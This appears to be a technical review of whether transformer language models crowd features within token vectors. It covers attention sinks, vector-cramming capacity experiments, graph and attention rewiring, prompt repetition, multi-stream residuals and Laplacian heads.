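Suppose a text has 100 ordinary tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Their entropy is 6.6 bits, the maximum for 100 vectors. Now add a first token whose vector is perpendicular to all of them and 100 times as long. The entropy falls to 0.15 bits, although the ordinary vectors have not changed. With 1,000 ordinary tokens instead of 100, the entropy would be about 1.3 bits. Entropy can therefore change with the length of a text even when the vectors are arranged in the same way.

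Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause by intervening. When they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the token's vector stayed within about twice the length of the others, entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In models where the massive activation builds up in several stages, they had to remove all of the stages to eliminate the valley.

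Sun and colleagues explain that each attention or MLP block in such models first rescales every token's raw vector to the same length. In the example above, rescaling would bring the entropy back to 6.7 bits, because all 101 vectors would be perpendicular and equally long. The valley can therefore be deep in the residual stream but absent from the input to the next block.

So near-zero entropy is evidence of crowding only if it persists after researchers leave out the first token and any others with massive activations, or rescale all the vectors. The same problem affects a second result in *Variable-Width Transformers*, that a model with narrower middle layers kept its entropy higher. This may be because the model spreads its information more evenly, or because its first-token vector is shorter.

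Neither possibility rules out crowding among the remaining tokens. Performance at different depths offers some indirect evidence. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer's vectors, and these worked best between 25 and 75 per cent of the way through the model, where the valley lies. Severe crowding should make linear classification harder, although a linear classifier can still separate features whose directions are close but not identical. By contrast, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that texts did not separate cleanly by meaning, rather than by shared words, until later layers, after entropy had begun to rise. The results may differ because of the tasks, since a classifier needs only one useful direction, whereas a comparison of whole vectors is affected by everything in them.

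### Which positions store information for later tokens

Attention sinks make it harder to identify positions that relay information. Even if many later tokens attend to a full stop, this does not show that the full stop holds a summary of its sentence. Massive activations also occur on punctuation and other delimiters, and Sun and colleagues found that the affected tokens have nearly constant vectors after rescaling, which they describe as working like extra parameters of the model. A position whose vector is almost the same for every text cannot store much about any particular text.

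The massive values occupy only a few dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks (each layer has two) adds them, and the 62nd cancels them. They also make the first token an even poorer control for studies of crowding, because they make its vector unlike all the others.

Researchers have to change what is at a position and observe the effect on a later prediction to establish that the position stores something for later use. Merullo and colleagues did this with the names in GPT-2. A head in an early layer marks repeated words with a signal that occupies two dimensions, very little of the available width. Adding or subtracting this signal at the position of one of the earlier names changed which name the mover head selected several layers later.

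Such storage may compete with a position's other job, predicting its own next token. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that around the middle of the network, models shift from computations that serve future tokens to computations that serve the current one. This would place the two kinds of work in different layers, but features stored for future tokens can stay in the residual stream while the model works on the current one. The load also depends on how much the features needed for the two jobs differ. For example, knowing that a sentence is in French helps to predict both the next word and the words after it, so storing that fact for later adds nothing to the load.

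### A thousand tokens in one vector

The strongest evidence against overfull positions comes from experiments on how much one vector can hold. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed a single trainable vector at the start of a model's input and froze the model's weights. For each text, they trained the vector for up to 5,000 steps, stopping once the model could reproduce the text from it.

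The number of bits in the vector sets an upper limit. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can specify at most

L = d × b / log₂|V|

tokens from a vocabulary of |V| tokens, if they are all equally likely. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256, this is about 3,860 tokens. The model reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens from books and from fan fiction published after its training. It also reproduced up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, so the result does not depend on having memorised the text or on being able to guess it.

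Kuratov and colleagues found a more consistent limit when they measured information instead of tokens. On average, the vector removed about 4,870 bits of uncertainty about the text for the books and 4,540 for the random words. Both are around 7 per cent of the 65,536 bits in the vector. By comparison, specifying the next token takes at most 17 bits.

These figures need correcting because Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model got 99 per cent of the tokens right when given the correct earlier tokens at each step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) showed that the remaining errors tend to fall on the first or second token, so a model generating the text by itself goes wrong immediately. They therefore added one token at a time and continued only while the reproduction was perfect. Llama 3.1 8B still reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens.

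Capacity depended on much more than vector width. Among models with 2,048-dimensional vectors, Kuratov and colleagues measured limits from 128 to 512 tokens. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained it, leaving the width unchanged. It could reproduce 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, and 400 with four, compared with 1,438 with all 32. So how much a vector can usefully hold also depends on the layers that read it.

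The crammed vector also interfered with normal processing. Tarasov and colleagues placed it in front of the original text and gave the model a multiple-choice test on how everyday situations continue. Accuracy fell from 62 to 41 per cent, even though the model could still read the full text. On a test that required the model to write its answer, adding a crammed vector reduced accuracy almost to zero, while adding a random vector did little harm. When they blocked attention to the crammed vector in the first several layers, accuracy on the multiple-choice test recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the text.

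Tarasov and colleagues conclude that cramming shows how easily a vector can steer a model, not how densely it can encode meaning. Still, the information needed to reproduce the random words must come from the vector, because the weights are frozen and the words are unpredictable. The later experiments show that this information is not in a form the model can use for other purposes.

### Far from full, but not necessarily uncrowded

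Cramming suggests that ordinary positions are unlikely to run out of raw storage. On the milder version of the routing explanation, though, a position becomes crowded when it has too many active features for later layers to read separately, which can happen long before it runs out of bits. By Vompa's formula for linear readouts on a typical input, 4,096 dimensions are enough for about 26 active features out of a million. Specifying which 26 takes only about 430 bits, less than a tenth of what the crammed vectors held.

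A crammed vector cannot give each of its facts a separate direction. If "token 500 is *river*" counts as a feature, a text of 1,438 tokens has about 184 million possible features, of which 1,438 are active. By the same formula, reading them all linearly would require a width of about 280,000. The model manages with 4,096 because it does not have to read them this way. It uses many nonlinear layers and reconstructs one token at a time, and each token it has already produced helps it find the next. Cramming therefore combines high capacity with heavy sharing of dimensions.

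This case is also artificial, because an optimiser can choose any vector, whereas in normal use a position's vector is the sum of what the heads and MLPs have written there. A narrow head can write only within its own subspace, and the model may never have learned to produce such dense codes during training. The experiments therefore give a lower bound on how much a vector can hold, but they don't show that the model's own heads and MLPs can deliver that much to it.

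The bolder reading is largely untouched, since cramming confirms only that there is room to separate features.

### Measuring overlap itself

None of these studies measured how the angles between known features change with context length. Merullo and colleagues came closest by mapping how the signals for different list positions divided up a small space, but they identified those positions by where a head attended and did not compare feature directions. Kuratov and colleagues reported cosines between whole vectors, not between features. Vectors trained from different starting points for the same 64-token text almost never had a cosine above 0.8, and they were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. This suggests that cramming has no fixed direction for each fact, and so no feature angles to compare.

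Among the other results, the list and multiple-choice tests measure accuracy, the sink studies measure attention, and cramming measures stored information. Matrix entropy, a form of effective rank, measures how evenly token vectors fill the space. All of these can change while the feature directions stay fixed.

Sparse autoencoders could measure crowding more directly within a single model. A researcher could apply one dictionary to the same passage with short and long preceding contexts, and record at each position how many entries are active and how much their directions interfere. Tokens with massive activations would need separate treatment because their large norms would dominate the reconstruction error. The error might also rise late in a long text just because the autoencoder was trained on shorter texts.

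Testing whether long contexts push the directions themselves together requires comparing different models. The small models that Barbero and colleagues trained would be a good starting point, because they differed in context length but had the same architecture, saw the same amount of text and reached similar losses. If routing pressure crowds features, the directions for the same features should lie closer together in the models trained on longer contexts. If attention sinks relieve that pressure, the difference may appear only in models that cannot form sinks.

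## Rewiring and other changes to the information flow

If constricted routing causes feature crowding, improving the routing without changing the model's width should move the features apart. Researchers have changed how information flows through graph networks and transformers in several ways, often improving accuracy. But almost none of these studies measured the angles between feature directions, which can stay the same even when a model retrieves facts better or keeps its tokens more distinct.

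In a graph network, an experimenter can add missing connections. A causal transformer already connects every token to all earlier ones, so the only connections left to add are those the mask forbids. Researchers have instead changed how heads weight the tokens, let the model read its prompt twice, or given each position more room. (Gated attention blocks, described earlier, add heads.) Each change relaxes a different constraint:

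| Change | Constraint it relaxes | Expected effect if that constraint causes crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Less attention to redundant or outdated tokens | Heads mix in tokens they don't need | Fewer active features at the receiving position |
| Repeating the prompt | Early tokens cannot draw on later ones | Tokens in the second copy carry fewer features that turn out not to matter |
| Several residual streams side by side | Each position has a vector of fixed width | Features spread out, although the heads and the mask stay the same |

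### Rewiring graphs

Graph rewiring changes the connections between nodes but not the nodes themselves. Most methods add or remove connections step by step to improve a measure of bottlenecks, such as curvature or effective resistance. Others overlay an expander graph, which has few connections but short routes between all its nodes. Lee notes that networks often use the rewired graph alongside the original, because the original connections also help with the task. Connecting all nodes in the last layer helped Alon and Yahav's networks, but connecting them in every layer gave poor results.

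Saber and Salehi-Abari (2025), in *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies*, tested five rewiring methods. They compared each graph with its own rewired version, so that differences between graphs could not distort the result. Their measure is the sensitivity of node v to node u after ℓ layers, as a share of v's sensitivity to all nodes. In a network without nonlinear functions, this share is

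(Ã^ℓ)ᵤᵥ / Σₖ (Ã^ℓ)ₖᵥ.

Ã is the graph's adjacency matrix with a connection from each node to itself, so the formula gives the proportion of all ℓ-step routes into v that start at u. The researchers increased ℓ from the graph's diameter, the distance between its two most distant nodes, to almost twice that. If the proportion shrank, they counted u and v as an over-squashed pair.

The table shows the average change in the share of over-squashed pairs, in percentage points, and the average change in accuracy. The researchers took the accuracy figures from the papers that introduced or tested the methods. Graph classification means labeling whole graphs, such as molecules, and node classification means labeling single nodes.

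| Method | Graph tasks: over-squashed pairs | Graph tasks: accuracy | Node tasks: over-squashed pairs | Node tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGL | −40 | −5.6% | +15 | +0.6% |
| BORF | −2.4 | +1.2% | −1.1 | +5.7% |
| FoSR | −1.4 | +5.6% | +5.7 | −0.4% |
| SDRF | −1.3 | +1.4% | +1.7 | −0.2% |
| GTR | +0.2 | +4.8% | not tested | not tested |

Rewiring usually reduced over-squashing in graph classification and often increased it in node classification, where most datasets had little to begin with. Accuracy did not follow the same pattern. DIGL, which adds by far the most connections, removed the most over-squashing in graph classification but harmed accuracy the most. Saber and Salehi-Abari suggest that it made the node vectors too similar and destroyed useful structure in the graph. For FoSR, however, larger reductions in over-squashing tended to go with larger gains in accuracy,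 with a correlation of −0.49 between the change in over-squashed pairs and the change in accuracy.

A weakness of the measure is that it records whether a node's share of influence is falling, not whether it is low. In a chain of four nodes, the far end accounts for 8 per cent of the three-step routes into the first node and 15 per cent of the five-step routes. Because this share rises, the method does not count the two end nodes as an over-squashed pair, although they are the furthest apart. It does count the first node and its immediate neighbour, whose share falls from 38 to 34 per cent. The results may therefore reflect how quickly influence settles as layers are added more than whether distant information gets through.

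The measure also depends only on the graph, so it has the same value for a network with 16 channels as for one with 1,000, and it does not reflect how features are arranged. Even eliminating over-squashing would not show how crowding was affected.

### Runway-aware rewiring

The nearest equivalent in a language model is the method that Lee and Clark call runway-aware rewiring. They argue from their runway bound that a head does not take account of how much of a token's information has already arrived through the tokens in between. Their method estimates this and adjusts the attention weights. For a destination token d and an earlier token m, it has three steps:

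1. It calculates a runway coefficient by comparing m with the token just before d: r = σ(h₍d−1₎ · hₘ). The sigmoid function σ turns the dot product into a number between 0 and 1. A high value means that token d − 1 resembles m, which the researchers take as a sign that m's information has already spread along the runway.
2. It multiplies the head's usual attention weight for m by 1 − r.
3. It divides all the new weights by their total, so that they sum to one again.

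The method skips the second step for the destination token, the token before it and the first token of the text. In practice, it compares the value vectors of one existing head and applies the same coefficients to every head in the layer, so it adds no parameters.

Suppose token 10 gives a weight of 0.4 to token 3, 0.3 to token 6, 0.2 to token 9 and 0.1 to itself. Token 9 closely resembles token 3 (coefficient 0.9) but not token 6 (0.2). Rescaling reduces the weights on tokens 3 and 6 to 0.04 and 0.24. After renormalisation, the weights on tokens 3, 6, 9 and 10 are about 0.07, 0.41, 0.34 and 0.17. Token 6 ends up with more weight than it started with, although the method increases weights only through renormalisation.

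The coefficient is only a rough guide to what information has passed along the runway, because two tokens can be similar without either having received anything from the other, for example if both are French nouns. Some of the benefit could also come from favouring the three exempt tokens. They keep their full weight, while a token unrelated to token d − 1 loses half of its weight, because a dot product of zero gives a coefficient of 0.5.

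Lee and Clark tested a standard transformer with ALiBi, a position scheme that reduces attention steadily with distance, as a simpler alternative. With about 750 million parameters, its validation loss was 2.917, compared with 2.894 for the rewired model, so a steady decline in attention with distance is unlikely to explain the gain. Setting every coefficient to 0.5 would show how much of the gain comes from the three exempt tokens.

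The main experiments compared standard and rewired models with 50 to 750 million parameters. Each model trained on 20 billion tokens, usually in contexts of 1,024 tokens. At that length, rewiring lowered the validation loss by only about 0.02. On whole books, the reduction grew from 0.03 at the training length to 0.24 at twice that length. The largest rewired model scored 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher than its standard counterpart on four of five reasoning benchmarks and 0.9 points lower on the fifth.

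Retrieval improved much more. The researchers hid a random five-digit passkey in ordinary text and asked models with 450 million parameters to repeat it. At 1,280 tokens, the rewired model succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time and the standard model less than 20 per cent. At 1,216 tokens, the standard model did worst when the passkey was in the middle of the text, but the rewired model did not. Rewiring reduced training throughput by 31 per cent and inference throughput by 10 per cent.

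Requiring all five digits to be right makes the retrieval gap look larger. If errors on the digits were independent, success rates of 60 and 20 per cent would correspond to about 90 and 72 per cent per digit. The largest gains also came beyond the training length, so better handling of distances not seen in training could produce them even if crowding played no part.

Lee and Clark did look inside the models, using Dirichlet energy, which Arroyo and colleagues define for a graph as

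E = Σ‖hᵤ − hᵥ‖²,

where the sum runs over connected pairs of nodes. In a transformer the nodes are tokens, and higher energy means that their vectors differ more. The rewired model had higher energy in the early and middle layers, but lower energy than the standard model at the end. Lee and Clark suggest that keeping tokens distinct early on allows more productive mixing later.

This measures tokens, not features. Doubling the length of every vector would quadruple the energy without changing any angles. Still, the paired models would suit a direct test because they have the same width, number of heads and training data. A researcher could train probes for the same features in both models and compare the angles at each layer.

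### Forget gates and selective attention

Two related methods reduce attention to tokens that may no longer be relevant. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) borrows the forget gate from recurrent networks. Each token has a gate, a single number that depends on the token's content. Before normalisation, the method multiplies the attention weight between two tokens by the product of the gates between them. Ten gates of 0.9 reduce the weight to about 35 per cent of its usual value. One gate near zero, perhaps at a change of subject, removes nearly all attention from later tokens to those before it.

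The resulting model did better than a standard transformer at predicting long texts, handling texts longer than those in training, and performing short-context tasks. The two were about equal on long-context tasks, and the gated model could still find a single fact in a long text almost perfectly if the text was within its training length. Heads can evidently take in less old information without losing the ability to retrieve it. But the gates also give the model information about distance, since their product shrinks as the number of intervening tokens grows, and this could account for part of the improvement.

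In selective attention, as Lee and Clark describe it, a token that attends to an earlier one adds to a penalty on that earlier token, which reduces the attention all later tokens pay to it. In a message that moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, "Thursday" might attend to "Tuesday", and later tokens would then largely ignore "Tuesday". The penalty is permanent, which would be a drawback if someone later asked for the original date. Runway-aware rewiring recalculates its coefficients for every destination, so a token can regain its weight.

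If the routing explanation is right, all three methods should reduce crowding mainly by lowering the number of features active at once. Counting active features at the same positions, with and without the gates, would test this. A lower count with the gates would support the milder reading, that routing fills a position with active features, but would not show whether the feature directions had changed.

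### Reading the prompt twice

Repeating the prompt gets around the causal mask without retraining the model. Tokens in the first copy can draw only on what comes before them, but those in the second can draw on the whole prompt. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) reports tests from early 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across 70 combinations of model and test, repetition significantly improved results in 47 and significantly worsened them in none. The threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would produce only three or four improvements.

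The largest gains came on lookup tasks. Given a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21 per cent of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97 per cent with two. On multiple-choice tests, repeating the prompt helped more when the answer options came before the question. This fits the earlier argument about preparing for unseen questions, because in that order the options' vectors can depend on the question only in the second copy.

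Extra positions alone did not help. When the researchers padded the prompt with full stops to the same length, accuracy did not improve. Lee offers a different reading of pause tokens, blank tokens that a model learns to use during training. They work better at the end of a prompt than at the beginning, and Lee suggests that they give the last real tokens a longer runway. The two findings are compatible, because none of the models in the padding test had learned to use the full stops, and the prompt told them to ignore them. (Commas between digits, which kept Gemma's vectors apart, divide a string up instead of extending it.)

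Letting the models reason step by step removed most of the benefit, probably because models often restate the question when they reason. Repetition then helped in five comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22.

Repeating part of a prompt may help a model about as much as repeating all of it. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated only the 15 per cent of tokens that were hardest for the model to predict, on the theory that it can recover the others from their context. They trained a small network to identify these tokens using the model's early layers. On Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 66.9 per cent with one copy of the prompt, 68.5 per cent with two copies and 68.3 per cent with only the selected tokens repeated. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, full repetition lowered accuracy from 62.5 to 60.3 per cent, whereas selective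 repetition raised it to 63.2 per cent.

In *PARTREP*, repeating about one token in seven recovers nearly all of the gain from repeating the whole prompt, which suggests that repetition does not work mainly by relieving overloaded positions throughout the prompt. However, each repeated token can attend to the entire prompt and collect information from the other tokens. *PARTREP* also introduces the repeated tokens with an instruction to pay attention to them, which could help by itself.

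Both studies measured accuracy and efficiency, and Leviathan and colleagues leave how the vectors differ between copies to future work. A sparse autoencoder could be used to compare them with little extra work, because every token appears twice in the same model. If the mask forces tokens to keep facts for questions that are never asked, fewer features should be active in the second copy than in the first. More active features in the second copy would be harder to interpret, since a token that can attend to the whole prompt also has more to represent. Like any test on a single trained model, this experiment could reveal a change in the number of active features but is unlikely to reveal a change in feature directions.

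### Widening the residual stream

Testing the rival explanation requires widening the vectors while keeping the routing the same. Comparing small and large transformers does not isolate the effect of width, because designers usually increase vector width and routing capacity together. Lee and Clark's smallest model has eight heads per layer and a width of 512, and their largest has 24 heads and a width of 1,536. If features overlapped less in the larger model, either change could be the reason.

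Hyper-connections come closer. They give each position several residual streams, x₁ to xₙ, each as wide as the original. At every attention or MLP layer f, the model does the following:

u = Σₛ pₛxₛ, v = f(u), x′ₛ = Σₜ Aₛₜxₜ + qₛv.

The weights pₛ determine how much the layer reads from each stream, the qₛ determine how much of its output goes back to each, and the matrix A mixes the streams. In the manifold-constrained version, each row and column of A sums to one, which keeps training stable. With four streams of 768 dimensions, a position can store 3,072 numbers, but each layer still reads a single vector of 768. The number and width of the heads stay the same, so the change mainly adds storage.

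The extra storage is less flexible than a single wider vector. A layer can read one stream and ignore another, but it cannot select individual features from each. Two features with the same direction in different streams stay separate only if the layer gives those streams different weights.

If models are short of width, they should put different information in each stream. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Ablate and Rescue*, using a language model with 781 million parameters and four streams. They set two streams to zero in one layer, measured how much the predictions changed, and then restored one. On average, restoring one stream undid between 58 and 84 per cent of the change, depending on the pair. They found no case in which the model needed both streams of a pair to recover. Some streams contributed more than others, and in the middle layers the streams formed two groups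 with similar representations.

Much of the added room therefore seems to hold partial copies. This is only weak evidence against a severe shortage of width, because the other two streams were intact throughout and could have supplied some of the missing information. Repeated mixing also makes the streams more alike, so the model may have had trouble keeping them separate even if separation would have helped.

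Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, trained a model in a way that encourages its streams to stay separate. They added two or four streams to ModernBERT, a pretrained text encoder, and trained it for document search with two objectives at once, one rewarding matches between words and the other matches in meaning. In some models both objectives used the average of all the streams, and in others each objective used its own half of them.

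Extra streams improved ranking little unless they had separate objectives. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, the smaller encoder scored 0.4315 with one stream and 0.4310 with two shared streams. Giving each objective its own stream raised the score to 0.4486. Four shared streams reached 0.4410 in the smaller encoder, but in the larger one they were no better than two. The shared streams remained very similar throughout the network, while streams with different objectives diverged in the last few layers.

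The shared streams stayed alike partly because they began as exact copies and both objectives depended only on their average, so little in training pushed them apart. This is relevant to crowding because it illustrates how a model can leave extra dimensions unused unless its training rewards separation. However, the encoder has no causal mask, and similarity between whole streams is weak evidence about the angles between features within them. Peng and colleagues also compared whole streams, so neither study shows whether wider storage reduced any overlap.

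### Heads that smooth token vectors

Runway-aware rewiring seems to link better performance with more distinct tokens, at least in the early and middle layers. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* reports improvements from the opposite effect. An ordinary head outputs an average of the value vectors, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. A Laplacian head subtracts that average from the token's own value vector:

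vᵢ − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ.

The output matrix can reverse the sign, and adding the result to the residual stream then moves the token towards the average. This lets the model directly make tokens more alike in some directions, or less alike if the sign is unchanged. The change adds no parameters and doesn't alter the width or the number of heads.

The researchers trained language models with 135 million, 477 million and 1.45 billion parameters. Replacing more heads generally improved the models' text predictions, and replacing all of them gave the best results. In the largest model, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text fell from 0.685 to 0.679. The vectors for the tokens of a text also became more concentrated. In the largest models, fewer directions accounted for 99 per cent of the vectors' variance, while tokens followed by different words became easier to separate.

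So performance can improve whether tokens become more distinct or more alike. The two methods may both help by removing redundant information, whatever happens to the overall similarity of the tokens. Lee and Clark worry about information that all tokens share, which an ordinary head passes on in full because its weights sum to one. A Laplacian head takes the difference between a token's own value vector and the attention-weighted average, so the shared part cancels. The differential transformer, another design that Lee discusses, may help for the same reason. It subtracts λ times a second set of attention weights from the first, so its combined weights sum to 1 − λ and it passes on only that fraction of the shared part.

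The experiments on image classifiers come closest to measuring feature overlap. With Laplacian heads, the token vectors from different parts of an image became more alike, but the vectors for different classes formed clearer and better separated clusters. The class averages moved towards a simplex, in which they are all equally far apart and as far apart as possible. For ten classes, the cosine between any two class averages in a simplex is −1/9 after subtracting the overall average. Because both effects occurred in the same networks, token similarity is a poor substitute for measuring features.

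This is also evidence that changing how attention mixes information can separate features at a fixed width. It is not evidence of a bottleneck, because the classifiers had no causal mask and the number of heads stayed the same. Image classes are also easy to separate, since the training labels directly reward the network for telling them apart. For the language models, the researchers measured the share of variance between groups of tokens with different next words. This share can rise even if the angles between the groups stay the same.
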